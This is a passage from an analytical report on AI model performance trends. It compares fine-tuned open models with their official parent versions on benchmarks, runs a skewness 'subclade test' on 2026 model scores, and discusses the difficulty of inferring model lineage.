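| Qwen2.5-3B | 479 | 58.8% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 650 | 59.9% | 78.3% | 79.1% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 280 | 43.1% | 55.6% | 69.6% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 617 | 60.1% | 71.3% | 74.7% | 6% |

About 9% of these models beat the best official version, compared with 88% of successors in commercial and official lines. The average model scored 11 to 18 points below the official version, while the best scored 1 to 14 points above it. Further development therefore spread out the scores within each family, mostly downwards.

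The small gains at the top may be partly luck, since the best of several hundred models will usually have scored above its true accuracy. On 2,500 questions, a single score has a standard error of nearly 1 point. The 14-point gain in the Mistral family is far too large to be luck, and Mistral-7B was also the weakest starting model, with the most room to improve.

However, the comparison puts fine-tuned models at a disadvantage. The official version is not always the direct parent, and many developers wanted a different skill or style. *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, describes models trained to sound more human, whose average benchmark scores barely changed. Some uploads in the Kahana study were also broken. But the study took the 300 most popular fine-tuned models in each tree and only 100 at random, and did the same for adapters (small add-ons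 to a model), so a fully random sample might well have done worse.

Counting every upload as an AI system would make the typical new system look much worse than the official models. But hardly anyone uses most uploads. Kahana and colleagues report that 0.0015% of the models on Hugging Face account for 95% of downloads.

Vake, Šinik and colleagues (2025), in *Is Open Source the Future of AI?*, found that average scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard rose over time for most types of model. They point out that people submit models they believe can compete, which filters out some of the weaker ones. New official models also give developers who fine-tune them a better starting point, so the average can rise even if fine-tuning adds nothing.

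### The subclade test on AI models

The subclade test checks whether a group well above the lower limit still has a longer tail of high scores. The 41 models in Epoch AI's data from the first half of 2026 allow a rough version of this test when split into 18 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and 23 from other developers.

The scores of all 41 models have a skewness of 0.36, a slight tail towards high scores. Skewness is negative within both subgroups, at −0.57 for the three leading companies and −0.17 for the rest. Wang's formula splits the overall figure into 0.03 from the difference between the subgroups, −0.36 from within them and 0.69 from their unequal variances. The upper tail therefore arises entirely because the leading companies' models score higher on average and vary more.

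Wang interpreted unequal variance as a passive trend, but here it arises because the leading companies deliberately sell models as different as GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.5 Pro, whose scores vary widely. The skewness estimates are also too uncertain to support much of a conclusion, with standard errors of about 0.4 for the 41 models together and 0.5 for each subgroup. Skewness can't reveal a pure shift, so the result doesn't rule one out.

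Larger subgroups exist among open models. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) assembled 2,934 models with leaderboard scores and at least partial records of parentage. Using family links to predict scores raised the correlation with actual performance by up to 7 to 10 percentage points over methods without them. With the same data, one could count how often a fine-tuned model beats its actual parent and calculate the skewness of scores within each large family.

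Two problems would remain. People choose which models to submit, so weak descendants may be missing, which would make a family look more skewed towards high scores than it is. The recorded parentage may also be wrong. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that parentage records rely on self-reports that can't be verified, and proposes inferring parentage from the probabilities that models assign to given texts. Tested on 25 small known trees, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time when it could use the original training examples. That is useful for checking a doubtful claim, but with about a quarter of the parents wrong, many of the measured steps would compare a model with something other than its parent.
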